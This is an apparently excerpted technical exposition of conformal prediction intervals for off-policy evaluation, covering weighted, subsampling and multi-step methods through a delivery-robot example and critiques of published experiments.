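In a typical log of 1,000 deliveries, 900 cost up to 10 and 100 cost more. The cheap ones have a total weight of 900 × 0.722 = 650 and the expensive ones 100 × 3.5 = 350. A candidate cost above 10 adds its own weight of 3.5, which brings the total to 1,003.5, and 90 percent of that is about 903. The cheap deliveries supply 650, and the remaining 253 requires 73 of the expensive ones. The bound is therefore the 73rd smallest of the 100 costs above 10, about 17.2. As the log grows, the bound approaches 17.1, the true 90th percentile under the target policy.

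Without weights, the bound would be the 901st smallest cost, just above 10. The weights raise the bound because they increase the 100 expensive deliveries' share of the total from 10 to 35 percent.

### When the bound is infinite

The original log of 19 deliveries, with costs up to 14.2, is too short to give a finite weighted 90 percent bound. The 18 cheap deliveries have a total weight of 13, and the expensive one has a weight of 3.5. A candidate cost above 10 also has a weight of 3.5, which brings the total to 20. The logged deliveries make up only 82.5 percent of that total, so their cumulative weight never reaches 90 percent and the threshold is infinite. The log does support a weighted 80 percent bound, which is 14.2.

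A candidate has a finite threshold only if the logged weights add up to at least (1 − α)/α times its own weight, which is 9 times for 90 percent coverage and 99 times for 99 percent. The weights average 1 under the logging policy, so their sum is roughly the number of calibration cases.

| Coverage | Cases needed without weights | Cases needed on average for a new case of weight 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
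| 90% | 9 | 32 |
| 99% | 99 | 347 |

The last column holds only on average because the sum varies from log to log. A log of exactly 32 deliveries gives a finite bound only if at least four of them cost more than 10, which happens about 40 percent of the time. Because no weight is below 0.722, a finite 90 percent bound is certain with 44 deliveries, and a finite 99 percent bound is certain with 480.

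An infinite bound preserves the coverage guarantee when the log contains little relevant data. If the logging policy had never taken the fast route, every cost above 10 would have an infinite weight. Taufiq and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) instead assigns an interval with no limits whenever the weight is infinite, so coverage never falls below the target however poorly the log matches the new situation. This works only if the analyst knows that the weight is infinite, and a fitted model will usually return a finite number.

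### Treating one action at a time

Lei and Candès predict a patient's outcome under one fixed action, such as a particular drug, using only the logged patients who received it. Doctors may have prescribed the drug more often to younger patients, so the contexts in this group differ from those of all patients, but the distribution of outcomes under the drug for a given context is the same. This is a covariate shift, and the weight is proportional to 1/πb(a | x), the inverse of the probability of receiving the drug, so recipients who were unlikely to get it count for more. If a trial assigned the drug with the same probability to everyone, the weights are equal and ordinary conformal prediction applies.

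These weights depend only on how the logged data were generated, not on an outcome model, so the guarantee is exact when the assignment probabilities are recorded. In simulations with 1,000 cases and a 95 percent target, Lei and Candès found coverage very close to the target in all eight settings. A Bayesian tree model fitted to the same data had coverage below the target when the noise varied with the context.

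The method requires a fixed action, but the robot's target policy mixes two. Taufiq and colleagues adapt it by building an interval for each action and taking the union. For the robot, the 90 percent bounds are 9 for the slow route and 18 for the fast one, so the combined bound is 18. Under the target policy, 93 percent of deliveries cost at most 18. The combined interval is wider, but its bound holds with at least 90 percent probability for any mix of the two routes, so an operator who has not yet settled on a policy may well prefer it.

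The two approaches use the log differently even when the target policy always takes the same action, such as the fast route. Lei and Candès would use the 200 or so fast deliveries among the 1,000 and discard the rest. Taufiq and colleagues would keep all 1,000, with weight 5 for costs above 10 and 0.556 for costs below 10, because a low-cost delivery is informative about fast routes whichever route the robot took. They compared the two methods on synthetic data with four actions and found that their method's coverage varied less from run to run, most clearly when calibration data were scarce.

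This gain requires more information, because the weight of 0.556 depends on the cost distributions of both routes, whereas Lei and Candès need only the probability of the fast route. An analyst who knew the cost distributions exactly could compute the bound directly and would not need conformal prediction. Taufiq and colleagues argue that calibration still helps when the outcome model is imperfect, because coverage depends on that model only through the weights. This is an empirical claim, which their experiments test.

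### How many cases the weighted log is worth

Unequal weights make a log less informative than its length suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

n_eff = (w_1 + ··· + w_n)² / (w_1² + ··· + w_n²).

The effective sample size is n if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For the robot it is about 0.59n, so 1,000 logged deliveries have an effective sample size of about 590.

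Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and resampled the test cases so that some wing designs and sound frequencies became more common. Over 5,000 random splits, 90 percent intervals covered 82.2 percent of the resampled cases on average without weights and 90.8 percent with them. Coverage varied more from split to split with the weights. The smaller effective sample size accounted for the extra variation, since the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted test data varied by almost exactly as much with only n_eff calibration cases.

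Weighting by outcome gives a larger effective sample size than weighting by action. With the action weights of 0.375 and 3.5, the same 1,000 deliveries have an effective sample size of only about 390. The outcome weight is the average of the action weights over the routes that could have produced that cost, so it varies less. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) uses the same idea to reduce the noise in estimates of a policy's average outcome.

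The operator can't tell from the effective sample size whether the bound will be finite, because its formula leaves out the weight of the new case. The log of 19 deliveries has an effective sample size of about 12.6, and 9 equally weighted cases are enough for a finite 90 percent bound. The bound for this log is still infinite.

### What the experiments found

Taufiq and colleagues began with synthetic data, where they knew the true weights. The context x was a single normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 3, there were four actions, and the outcome of action a was a times x plus noise. Each context had one designated action. The logging policy chose that action 10 percent of the time, and the target policy that differed most from the logging policy chose it 70 percent of the time. They used 1,000 training cases and 5,000 calibration cases, aimed for 90 percent coverage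 and averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Method | Coverage, same policy | Coverage, largest change | Length, same policy | Length, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 0.90 | 0.91 | 9.08 | 9.97 |
| Weighted conformal, true weights | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8.91 | 9.59 |
| Unweighted conformal | 0.90 | 0.85 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Union of one interval per action | 0.96 | 0.96 | 10.66 | 11.40 |
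| Sampling from the outcome model | 0.90 | 0.87 | 8.78 | 8.33 |
| Reweighted outcomes, same range for all contexts | 0.89 | 0.94 | 24.14 | 43.12 |

The unweighted intervals stay the same length for every target policy, and their coverage drops to 0.85. The weighted intervals grow about 10 percent longer and keep their coverage. In the last row, a single range for everyone is more than four times as long as the weighted interval after the largest change, which shows how much the context matters.

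The fifth row helps show whether calibration is worthwhile. Its method uses the same kind of fitted outcome model as the weighted method, but skips calibration and takes the quantiles of outcomes simulated from the model as the interval. Its coverage falls to 0.87 as the policies diverge, while the weighted method with estimated weights stays at or just above 0.90. This supports Taufiq and colleagues' argument, but only for one simple data-generating process in which their normal model of the noise had the correct shape.

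The other main test used the Microsoft Ranking dataset, which contains 30,000 pairs of a user and a website, each scored from 0 to 4 for how relevant the website was to that user. For each user, Taufiq and colleagues drew five websites. The action was to recommend one of them, and the outcome was its relevance score. Half of the time, the logging policy recommended the website that a trained model ranked highest, and otherwise it picked one of the rest at random. The target policies followed the model progressively less often, down to 10 percent of the time. With 5,000 calibration cases and 10 runs, the weighted method's coverage was between 0.89 and 0.91 for every target policy.

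This time, unweighted conformal prediction covered too much instead of too little, with coverage rising from 0.91 to 0.96 as the policies diverged. Its prediction sets were larger than necessary, which an operator who checked only for at least 90 percent coverage would not notice.

The same kind of policy change can raise unweighted coverage on one problem and lower it on another. Taufiq and colleagues also turned several classification datasets into decision problems, in which the action is to guess a label and the outcome is whether the guess is right. On a letter-recognition dataset, the logging policy again followed a trained model half of the time. Unweighted coverage fell to 0.81 when the target policy followed the model 5 percent of the time, and rose to 0.99 when it did so 95 percent of the time. Relying less on the model lowered coverage here but raised it in the ranking test. The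 weighted method's coverage on the letters was 0.91 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, which is somewhat too high.

### Poor overlap

Two policies overlap well if actions common under one are also common under the other. Taufiq and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using a continuous action, which can be thought of as a dose. The logging policy chose doses around a quarter of the context value, with a standard deviation of 1, and the target policies gave doses up to 2.5 higher. The outcome was the dose plus the context plus noise. They again used 5,000 calibration cases.

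Unweighted coverage was 0.82 when doses were higher by 1 and 0.60 when they were higher by 2. With the true weights, coverage was 0.91 and 0.96. By the formula above, the 5,000 weighted cases are equivalent to about 3,000 unweighted cases at a shift of 1, 680 at a shift of 2 and 220 at a shift of 2.5. Weighting by dose instead of outcome would leave only about 90 at a shift of 2.

With the true weights, the average interval length grew from 4.73 with no shift to 7.57 at a shift of 2, although a higher dose in this simulation raises outcomes without making them more variable. An ideal interval would move up with the outcomes and keep a length of about 4.65. The weights correct only the threshold, and the score still measures how far an outcome lies from the logging policy's range, so the weighted interval must widen to cover the higher outcomes. Tibshirani and colleagues make the same point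 about their own test, where they left the regression unadjusted for simplicity.

Poor overlap also keeps very high outcomes in the prediction set. In this simulation the weight grows without limit as the outcome rises, so a high enough candidate always puts more than 10 percent of the total weight at infinity and stays in the set. At a shift of 2 with 5,000 cases, these are the outcomes more than about 7.3 above the logged average for their context. Fewer than one in 10,000 outcomes under the target policy are that high, so an operator loses almost no coverage by dropping them.

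These figures assume the true weights, which an operator would not have. For shifts up to 1.5, estimated weights gave results close to those with true weights. At the largest shifts, the weight estimates were poor and coverage fell below 90 percent. Taufiq and colleagues attribute this to a lack of overlap, since at those shifts the log contains few doses like those the target policy would give.

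## Keeping only the logged cases that fit the new policy

Weighting a case by its outcome requires estimating how likely that outcome is under each action, which is hard when the context is a full patient file. Zhang and colleagues avoid this estimate by selecting logged cases so that, in any given context, their outcomes follow the distribution that the target policy would produce. They then calibrate only on those cases. The selection rule needs care because the simplest one gives the wrong mix of actions.

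### Why plain matching fails

The simplest rule is to draw an action from the target policy for each logged case and keep the case if the drawn action equals the logged one. Ordinary conformal prediction then runs on the kept cases.

The robot's logged deliveries took the slow route with probability 0.8, and a draw from the target policy matches that route with probability 0.3, so kept slow deliveries make up 24 percent of the log. Kept fast deliveries make up 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent. The fast route's share of the kept cases is therefore 0.14/0.38, or 37 percent, when it should be 70 percent. The 90 percent bound c solves 0.37 × (20 − c)/20 = 0.1, which gives about 14.6. Under the target policy, 19 percent of deliveries exceed this bound, so it covers 81 percent. This is better than the 65 percent without any correction, but a longer log would not improve it.

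Plain matching goes wrong because the share of action a among the kept cases is proportional to π*(a | x) · πb(a | x), so the mix still depends on the logging policy. The error can go in either direction. If the logging policy had taken the fast route 80 percent of the time, 90 percent of the kept cases would be fast deliveries, and the bound would cover 92 percent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a given context, plain matching gives the right distribution of outcomes if the target policy is deterministic or the logging policy chooses every action with equal probability. They also say that it works only in these two cases, which is true when there are two actions with different outcome distributions. With three or more actions, it is enough that the logging policy gives equal probability to all the actions the target policy may take.

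Even when the target policy is deterministic, the result applies to one context at a time, and the kept cases can still have the wrong mix of contexts. Suppose the log records the weather, half of the days are wet, and the new policy takes the slow route on wet days and the fast one on dry days. The logging policy takes the fast route 20 percent of the time in any weather. Plain matching then keeps 80 percent of the wet-day deliveries and only 20 percent of the dry-day ones. Pooling the kept costs gives a 90 percent bound of 10, which covers only 75 percent of deliveries under the new policy. A uniform logging policy avoids this problem because matching keeps the same share of cases in every context.

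### The pseudo-policy

The repair is to draw the comparison action from a different policy, which Zhang and colleagues call a pseudo-policy. Its probabilities are proportional to the ratio of target to logging probability:

π_a(a | x) = [π*(a | x) / πb(a | x)] / S(x), where S(x) = Σ_a π*(a | x) / πb(a | x).

Nobody ever runs this policy. The analyst only uses it to decide which cases to keep, and the division by πb cancels the logging policy's influence. In context x, the probability that a logged case has action a and that the draw matches it is

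πb(a | x) · π_a(a | x) = π*(a | x) / S(x).

Summing this over the actions gives 1/S(x), the probability of keeping a case in context x. Dividing the term for action a by that sum gives π*(a | x), so a kept case has action a with the same probability as under the target policy.

The kept outcomes then also follow the new policy's distribution. The draw depends on the context but not on the outcome, so the kept cases with action a still have outcomes distributed as P(y | x, a). Averaging these distributions over actions with weights π*(a | x) gives P_π*(y | x). This step relies on the standing assumption about unrecorded causes.

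For the robot, the ratios are 0.375 for the slow route and 3.5 for the fast one, so S = 3.875. The pseudo-policy takes the fast route with probability 3.5/3.875, or about 90 percent. Matching against it keeps 90 percent of the logged fast deliveries and 10 percent of the slow ones. In total, this keeps 1/3.875, or 26 percent, of the log, and 70 percent of the kept deliveries took the fast route. From a log of 1,000 deliveries, about 258 remain, and their 90 percent bound is close to the correct 17.1.

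The contexts still need a correction. A case in context x is kept with probability 1/S(x), so contexts where S(x) is large are underrepresented among the kept cases. This is an ordinary covariate shift, and weighting each kept case by S(x) corrects it. In the weather example, 80 percent of wet-day cases and 20 percent of dry-day cases are kept, so the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5. These weights raise the bound from 10 to the correct value of 16. For a deterministic policy, S(x) is the inverse of the logged action's probability, the same weight that Lei and Candès use for a single fixed treatment.

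The complete procedure is as follows.

1. Split the log into training and calibration data, and estimate the logging probabilities on the training data if they are not on record.
2. For every case in both parts, draw an action from the pseudo-policy and keep the case if it matches the logged action.
3. On the kept training cases, fit a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome given the context.
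4. Compute the quantile score of each kept calibration case.
5. Weight each of these cases, and the new one, by S(x), and compute the weighted threshold as before.
6. Widen or narrow the fitted range for the new context by that threshold.

The weight no longer depends on the candidate outcome, so the analyst doesn't need to test a grid of candidates, and the prediction set cannot have a gap.

The score also improves because its quantiles are fitted to cases that already represent the target policy, so the fitted range shifts when that policy's outcomes do. The method of Taufiq and colleagues fits its quantiles to the logged outcomes, which is why its intervals had to widen when the target policy gave higher doses. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the logging policy is known and the quantile estimates converge to the truth, the interval approaches the ideal one, which runs between the true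 quantiles of the target policy's outcomes.

### How much of the log survives

This selection can discard much of the data, even when the two policies are identical. All the ratios are then 1, so with m actions S(x) equals m and the analyst keeps one case in m. With ten possible actions, the analyst would discard 90 percent of the log.

Wan and colleagues select cases by rejection sampling instead. Let B be the largest ratio of target to logging probability over all contexts and actions. They keep each case with probability equal to its ratio divided by B, so 1/B of the log remains. Because B is the same in every context, the kept cases have the same distribution of contexts and outcomes as cases generated by the target policy, and ordinary conformal prediction applies without weights.

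| Target policy for the robot | Kept by the pseudo-policy | Kept by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route 20% of the time (no change) | 50% | 100% |
| Fast route 70% of the time | 26% | 29% |
| Always the fast route | 20% | 20% |

Without contexts, rejection sampling keeps at least as many cases as the pseudo-policy, because the largest ratio cannot exceed the sum of the ratios. With contexts, it can keep far fewer. If the target policy is 50 times as likely as the logging policy to take some action in one rare context, B is at least 50, and rejection sampling keeps at most 2 percent of the logged cases in every context. The pseudo-policy discards such a large share only in the rare context, but the few cases it keeps there have weights of 50 or more.

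Rejection sampling also works with a continuous action such as a dose, provided B is finite. Matching fails in this setting because two independently drawn doses are almost never equal, and Zhang and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work. Wan and colleagues tested ordinary conformal prediction on the cases left by rejection sampling, in a simulation with a continuous action and an 80 percent coverage target. The intervals reached the target in most runs without a model of the outcome density. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller sample tends to make the intervals more conservative.

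In the later paper *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), who include an author of the matching method, call it largely limited to short problems with a finite set of actions. In an episode with several actions, a case must match at every step, so the share of cases kept shrinks quickly as episodes get longer.

### Using every case with a weight

Instead of keeping or discarding a case at random, the analyst can retain every case and multiply its weight by its probability of surviving. A case with context x and logged action a then has weight

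π_a(a | x) · S(x) = π*(a | x) / πb(a | x).

The sum S(x) cancels, leaving the ordinary ratio of target to logging probability. For the robot, 0.097 × 3.875 gives 0.375 for a slow delivery, and 0.903 × 3.875 gives 3.5 for a fast one. The operator used these same weights to estimate the average cost.

The new case still needs a weight, but its action is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues give it the weight S(x), which depends only on its context. S(x) is the sum of the ratios, so it is at least as large as the ratio for whichever action the target policy takes. A larger weight at infinity can only raise the threshold, so the interval is conservative.

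The same argument allows a smaller weight for the new case, the largest single ratio in its context. This matters when the log is short. If the policy has not changed, the 19 logged deliveries from the first example each have weight 1, and the new delivery has weight S = 2. The total is 21, and 90 percent of it is 18.9, so the bound is the 19th smallest cost, 14.2. Giving the new delivery the largest ratio, 1, as its weight lowers the bound to 9.8, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

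Using all the cases instead of one subsample helps some bounds more than others. With 1,000 deliveries, it lowers the standard error of the robot's upper bound only from about 0.53 to 0.50, because that bound depends almost entirely on fast deliveries and the pseudo-policy already keeps 90 percent of those. The lower end of a two-sided 90 percent interval also depends on slow deliveries, so its standard error falls more, from 0.21 to 0.15.

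### Repeating the draw

The other extension keeps the subsampling but removes most of its randomness. Two analysts with the same log and code will get different bounds if their random draws differ. For the robot with 1,000 deliveries, a new set of draws typically moves the bound by about 0.2, and the change is larger with a shorter log. An analyst who redraws until the bound looks low enough also loses the guarantee, which applies to a single draw not chosen for its result.

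Zhang and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure B times and combine the results through p-values. The p-value of a candidate outcome is the share of the total weight held by cases with scores at least as high as the candidate's, including the new case. Suppose a subsample has 258 deliveries, of which 9 cost more than 19. The p-value of a cost of 19 is then 10/259, or about 4 percent. This is below 10 percent, so a 90 percent bound excludes 19. If 36 deliveries cost more than 16, the p-value of 16 is 37/259, or about 14 percent, and the bound includes 16.

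Each candidate has B p-values, one from each subsample, and the analyst compares a chosen quantile of them with a cutoff. If the quantile is the median, this amounts to building each interval with error rate α/2 and keeping the candidates that lie in more than half of the intervals. For a one-sided bound on cost, the result is the median of the B bounds.

Each interval's error rate must be α/2 because the intervals come from the same log and tend to miss the new outcome together. On average, at most Bα/2 of the B intervals miss it, however strongly they depend on one another. The vote excludes the new outcome only if at least B/2 of them miss it, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most (Bα/2)/(B/2) = α.

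The idea comes from *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (Solari and Djordjilović, 2021), which used it to combine intervals from different random splits of the data. The paper calls the halved error rate "a small but not negligible price". For the robot, halving the error rate gives a bound of about 18.6 instead of 17.1, because the median of many 95 percent bounds lies near the 95th percentile. The combined set may also not be a single interval, even if every set that goes into it is one.

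Adding more repetitions makes the result more stable but does not make the combined sets smaller. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) compared results for 1 to 50 splits and found that the number of splits had little effect on set size.

### What the coverage theorems require

Zhang and colleagues' strongest result applies when the logging probabilities are known, as they are after a randomized experiment like the one that produced their company data. The basic method then covers the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α for any sample size. They call this exact coverage, although the probability can be higher than 1 − α. The result also requires the average of S(X) over contexts to be finite. This follows from their assumption that every logging probability is at least some positive c, since S(x) is then at most 1/c. The guarantee holds even if the quantile model is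 poor, and the method doesn't use the outcome density.

When the analyst has to estimate the logging policy, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α only in the limit as the training data grow. It requires that the average error of the estimated inverse probabilities 1/πb(a | x) go to zero for every action and that the estimated weights have finite averages. The theorem gives no bound on how far coverage may fall short with a given log.

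For the importance-weighted and repeated versions, Zhang and colleagues prove only the asymptotic result, under the same conditions. They remark, correctly, that both versions also have exact coverage when the logging policy is known. For the repeated version, this follows because Markov's inequality holds at any sample size. For the importance-weighted version, it follows from treating the context and action together as the covariate, because S(x) is never smaller than the new case's true weight.

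### The one-stage simulations

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with two actions and four context variables, each uniform between 0 and 1. The noise in the outcome was twice as large under action 1 as under action 0. They ran 100 repetitions, each with 2,000 observations, and used three quarters of the observations for training. The target was 90 percent coverage on 10,000 new cases. They also ran a high-dimensional version with 96 additional variables that had no effect.

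At the center of the context range, the logging policy takes action 1 about 18 percent of the time and the target policy about 38 percent. By a rough calculation, plain matching would leave a sample in which only 12 percent of the cases have action 1. Because that action is the noisier one, the prediction interval would be about 11 units long instead of about 14, and would cover about 83 percent of outcomes.

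In the simulations, plain matching covered significantly too little. So did importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator, two standard methods for estimating a policy's average outcome. Zhang and colleagues adapted these two methods to individual contexts by averaging over similar cases, and tested them only in the low-dimensional setting. The low coverage of these two methods is unsurprising, because they give confidence intervals for an average. Importance sampling covered too little even though Zhang and colleagues had tuned it by hand for the best coverage it could reach.

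The basic method and its extensions reached 90 percent coverage in most cases, in both low and high dimensions. The repeated versions, with and without importance weights, did best, and their results varied much less between simulations. Importance weighting helped most clearly in the two-stage tests, where few cases remain after matching. It had less room to help in the one-stage test, where the pseudo-policy keeps roughly a third of the cases.

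The comparison of interval lengths is less informative. Zhang and colleagues plot the average lengths but do not tabulate them or rank the variants by length. The plotted values in the one-stage tests run from roughly 10 to 18, which is consistent with the estimate of 14 above. The shortest intervals are not necessarily the best, since methods that undercover tend to produce short intervals.

The repeated versions that gave good results also differ from the version the theorem covers. To get shorter intervals, Zhang and colleagues built each one with error rate α instead of α/2, which lowers the coverage guaranteed by Markov's inequality to 80 percent for a 90 percent target. They used 100 repetitions in low dimension and 50 in high dimension.

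There is some reason to expect coverage above 80 percent in practice. Solari and Djordjilović show that the full error rate is safe if the number of intervals that miss is not skewed toward high values, in a sense they define. On crime rates in American communities, without any change of policy, their version of this shortcut had about the same coverage and width as a single split and was much more stable. But the condition is hard to verify from a log, so an operator who needs a guarantee should either halve the error rate and accept wider intervals or use the importance-weighted version, which involves no vote.

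The simulations were also favorable because the analysts estimated the logging policy by logistic regression, and the simulated policy had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

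## Intervals for whole episodes and long horizons

Suppose an episode is now a shift of five deliveries instead of one. The robot picks each route independently, with the same probabilities as before, and the return is the total cost of the shift. Under the logging policy, 90 percent of shifts cost at most about 42. Under the target policy, 49 percent of shifts cost more than that, and the correct 90 percent bound is about 59. The uncorrected bound failed 35 percent of the time for a single delivery, so the same change of policy makes it fail more often over five.

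The difficulty with long episodes is correcting for a new policy. If the policy has not changed, ordinary conformal prediction can produce intervals for the return, because each episode counts as one data point however strongly its steps depend on one another. Gan and colleagues cite *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) as early work on such intervals.

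### The environment drops out of the weight

The usual model of an episode with several steps is a Markov decision process. At step t the system is in a state x_t, the policy picks an action a_t, and the system yields a reward r_t and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward, q, and of the next state, T, depend only on the current state and action. The probability of a whole trajectory τ of H steps, given its start x_1, is then

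P_π(τ | x_1) = π(a_1 | x_1) q(r_1 | x_1, a_1) · Π_{t=2..H} T(x_t | x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) π(a_t | x_t) q(r_t | x_t, a_t).

To get the weight of the trajectory, divide this probability under the target policy by the same probability under the logging policy. The factors T and q describe the environment, which is the same under both policies, so they cancel:

W(τ) = Π_{t=1..H} π*(a_t | x_t) / πb(a_t | x_t).

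The analyst therefore needs only the action probabilities at each step, and doesn't need to know how patients respond to drugs or how stock levels change. A shift in which the robot took the fast route twice and the slow route three times has weight 3.5² × 0.375³, or about 0.65.

The assumption about unrecorded causes must now hold at every step. Given the history recorded up to that step, nothing else may influence both the logged action and what happens afterwards. A doctor who raises a dose because a patient looks unwell, but doesn't record how the patient looked, violates this assumption even if the first decision of the episode was randomized.

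### How fast the log runs out

The weights multiply, so they spread out quickly as episodes get longer. The table shows what to expect from a log of 2,000 shifts.

| Fast routes in the shift | Logged shifts | Weight | Share of shifts under the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 655 | 0.007 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 819 | 0.07 | 3% |
| 2 | 410 | 0.65 | 13% |
| 3 | 102 | 6.0 | 31% |
| 4 | 13 | 56 | 36% |
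| 5 | 0.6 | 525 | 17% |

More than half of the target policy's shifts include four or five fast routes, but only about 13 logged shifts are available to represent them. There is a better than even chance that no logged shift has five.

Subsampling with the pseudo-policy keeps 25.8 percent of single deliveries. It keeps a five-delivery shift only if the drawn action matches the logged one all five times, which happens with probability 0.258⁵, or about 0.11 percent. That leaves about 2 of 2,000 shifts. If the analyst instead keeps every shift and weights it by W(τ), the effective sample size is 39 percent of the log for one step and 0.39⁵, or about 0.9 percent, for five, which is equivalent to about 18 of 2,000 shifts.

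Neither version gives a finite 90 percent bound from such a log. Subsampling needs at least 9 surviving shifts, which takes about 7,900 logged shifts on average. The importance-weighted version gives the new shift a weight of 3.875⁵, or about 874, and needs the logged weights to add up to 9 times that, which also takes about 7,900 shifts.

Weighting loses much less of the sample when the policies are similar. If the target policy took the fast route 30 percent of the time instead of 70, weighting would leave an effective sample of 74 percent after five steps. Subsampling would still keep only 1.3 percent of the shifts, because a match depends on chance even when the two policies agree.

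### Matching an action at every step

The multi-stage method of Zhang and colleagues is the full subsampling version. It allows policies that depend on the whole history of an episode, not only the current state.

1. Estimate the logging probabilities at each step on the training data, unless they are on record.
2. At each step of each logged episode, draw an action from the pseudo-policy given the recorded history so far. Keep the episode if every drawn action matches the logged one.
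3. Fit a model that predicts, from the starting state alone, whether an episode survives. The weight of a surviving episode is the inverse of that probability.
4. Fit the quantiles and compute the weighted threshold on the surviving episodes, as in the one-step method.

The method as described handles an outcome observed at the end of an episode. When rewards arrive at every step, Zhang and colleagues suggest one interval per step and leave combining them to future work. Combining intervals seems unnecessary for a total over a fixed number of steps, since the sum of the rewards can serve as the final outcome.

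Step 3 has a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for a given start, the surviving episodes have the same distribution of outcomes as episodes under the target policy. This is true at the last decision, given everything before it, but generally not for the whole episode given only its start. The chance of a match at a later step can depend on the state reached by then, so the matching can favor some states over others.

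In the earlier weather example, matching kept too few dry-day episodes, and weights of 1.25 and 5 corrected the mix because the weather was part of the context. If the robot learns the weather only after the episode has started, all episodes look the same at the start and so get the same weight. The bound then stays at 10 and covers 75 percent.

Weighting each surviving episode by the product of the sums S along its path fixes this, and again gives weights of 1.25 and 5 here. The new episode's path is unknown, so its weight must be the largest possible product, which makes the interval conservative.

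Zhang and colleagues tested the method at horizons of 3, 4 and 5 steps, with a coverage target of 90 percent. They used 2,000 episodes, a quarter of them for calibration. The state was a single number that drifted with noise, there were two actions, and the return was the final state. Coverage was generally at the target for the basic method and its extensions.

This is weak evidence, for three reasons. The choice of actions could change the return by at most 0.2, while the noise in the last step alone had a standard deviation of 0.5, so an interval with no correction would have covered about as well. The chance of a match was also close to one half in every likely state, so the test could not expose the problem in step 3. And by a rough calculation, only about 60 of the 500 calibration episodes remain at three steps and 14 at five. In some runs fewer than 9 would remain, and the interval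 would then be infinite, which counts as covering. The results for these horizons include coverage but not interval length, so it is unclear how often this happened. Zhang and colleagues say that the method would be inefficient over long horizons and that they do not know how to avoid this.

### Averaging the weights of similar episodes

Foffano and colleagues keep all the episodes and reduce the spread of the weights instead. The score of an episode depends only on its start x and its return y, so the weight only has to reflect how much more often that pair occurs under the target policy. This is the average trajectory weight over all logged episodes with the same start and return:

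w(x, y) = E_πb[ W(τ) | x_1 = x, return = y ].

The variance of W(τ) comes from differences between groups of episodes with the same start and return, and from differences within those groups. Averaging within each group lowers the variance by removing the differences within groups, which are irrelevant to the score. For a single delivery, the same step replaced action weights with outcome weights and raised the effective sample from 39 to 59 percent.

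The gain is larger for longer episodes. A shift with five fast routes and a total cost of 45 has a trajectory weight of 525, but most logged shifts with that total took the fast route only once or twice, so the average weight for a total of 45 is 2.7. With exact averages, the effective sample for the robot's five-delivery shifts rises from 18 to about 290 of 2,000. The 90 percent bound also becomes finite in practice, because only total costs above about 80 have weights so large that they always stay in the prediction set, and about one shift in a thousand costs that much under the target policy.

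However, the analyst has to estimate the averages, and Foffano and colleagues consider three ways of doing so.

The first is to fit a model of the transitions and rewards, simulate many episodes under each policy, and compare how often each policy's episodes end with return y. Almost no simulated episode has exactly a given return, and they report that this approach, which worked for single decisions, fails for long episodes. It also requires a model of the environment, which the cancellation had made unnecessary.

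The empirical estimate is simpler. For each pair (x, y), it averages W(τ) over the training episodes with start x and return y. This works only if starts and returns take a limited number of values. If returns are continuous, no two episodes have the same return, so each average covers a single episode and equals that episode's trajectory weight.

Foffano and colleagues prove how many episodes per pair are enough. If all trajectory weights lie between m and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within ε of the truth, provided that each pair has at least

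(M − m)² / (2ε²) · ln(2 · (number of starts) · (number of returns) / δ)

episodes. For the robot M is 525. If the operator rounds total costs to whole units and wants every weight to within 1 with 95 percent confidence, the formula asks for over a million shifts for each total. It is pessimistic because it uses only the range of the weights and not how rare the largest are, but it shows how the cost grows, since M is multiplied by 3.5 with every step.

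The regression estimate replaces the groups with a fitted function. The function f that minimizes

E_πb[ ( W(τ) − f(x, y) )² ]

is exactly w(x, y), because the best prediction of a quantity under squared error is its conditional mean. The analyst can therefore train a neural network to predict the trajectory weight from the start and the return, and it can interpolate between returns that the log doesn't contain. Foffano and colleagues warn that for long episodes most trajectory weights are close to 0 and a few are enormous, so the network tends to learn to output 0 everywhere. In the robot's log, 74 percent of the shifts have a weight below 0.1.

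None of these estimates adds information to the log. Averaging makes the weights more even, but the estimated average for an expensive shift still depends on the few logged shifts with four or five fast routes. Averaging therefore replaces some of the problem of a small effective sample size with errors in the weights.

### A separate threshold for each end

The usual quantile score has one threshold for both ends, so the interval stays centered on the logging policy's returns and has to widen when the new policy shifts them, as it did with the higher doses in the test by Taufiq and colleagues. Foffano and colleagues use a score for each end,

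s_0(x, y) = lo(x) − y and s_1(x, y) = y − hi(x),

and compute a weighted threshold for each, at level 1 − α/2 instead of 1 − α. The interval contains the outcomes that pass both tests. The new return fails each test with probability at most α/2, so it fails at least one with probability at most α, and the coverage guarantee is unchanged.

Suppose that the logging policy's returns are normally distributed and that 90 percent of them lie between 20 and 40. The new policy adds 10 to every return, so the ideal interval is 30 to 50. With one threshold, the interval has to widen equally at both ends until it covers 90 percent of the new policy's returns, which gives about 12 to 48. With two thresholds, it is 30 to 50.

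This requires more weight in the log, because a finite threshold at 95 percent needs logged weights that add up to at least 19 times the weight of the new case, compared with 9 times at 90 percent. With long episodes, the logged weights seldom reach that total. An operator who needs only an upper bound on cost can avoid this stricter requirement by using s_1 alone at the full error rate.

Foffano and colleagues also try using the return itself as the score, without a model. The interval then runs between two weighted quantiles of the logged returns. It adjusts well to the new policy, but the starting state affects it only through the weight of the new case, so with a long log the interval is nearly the same for every starting state.

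### Inventory control over 20 and 40 steps

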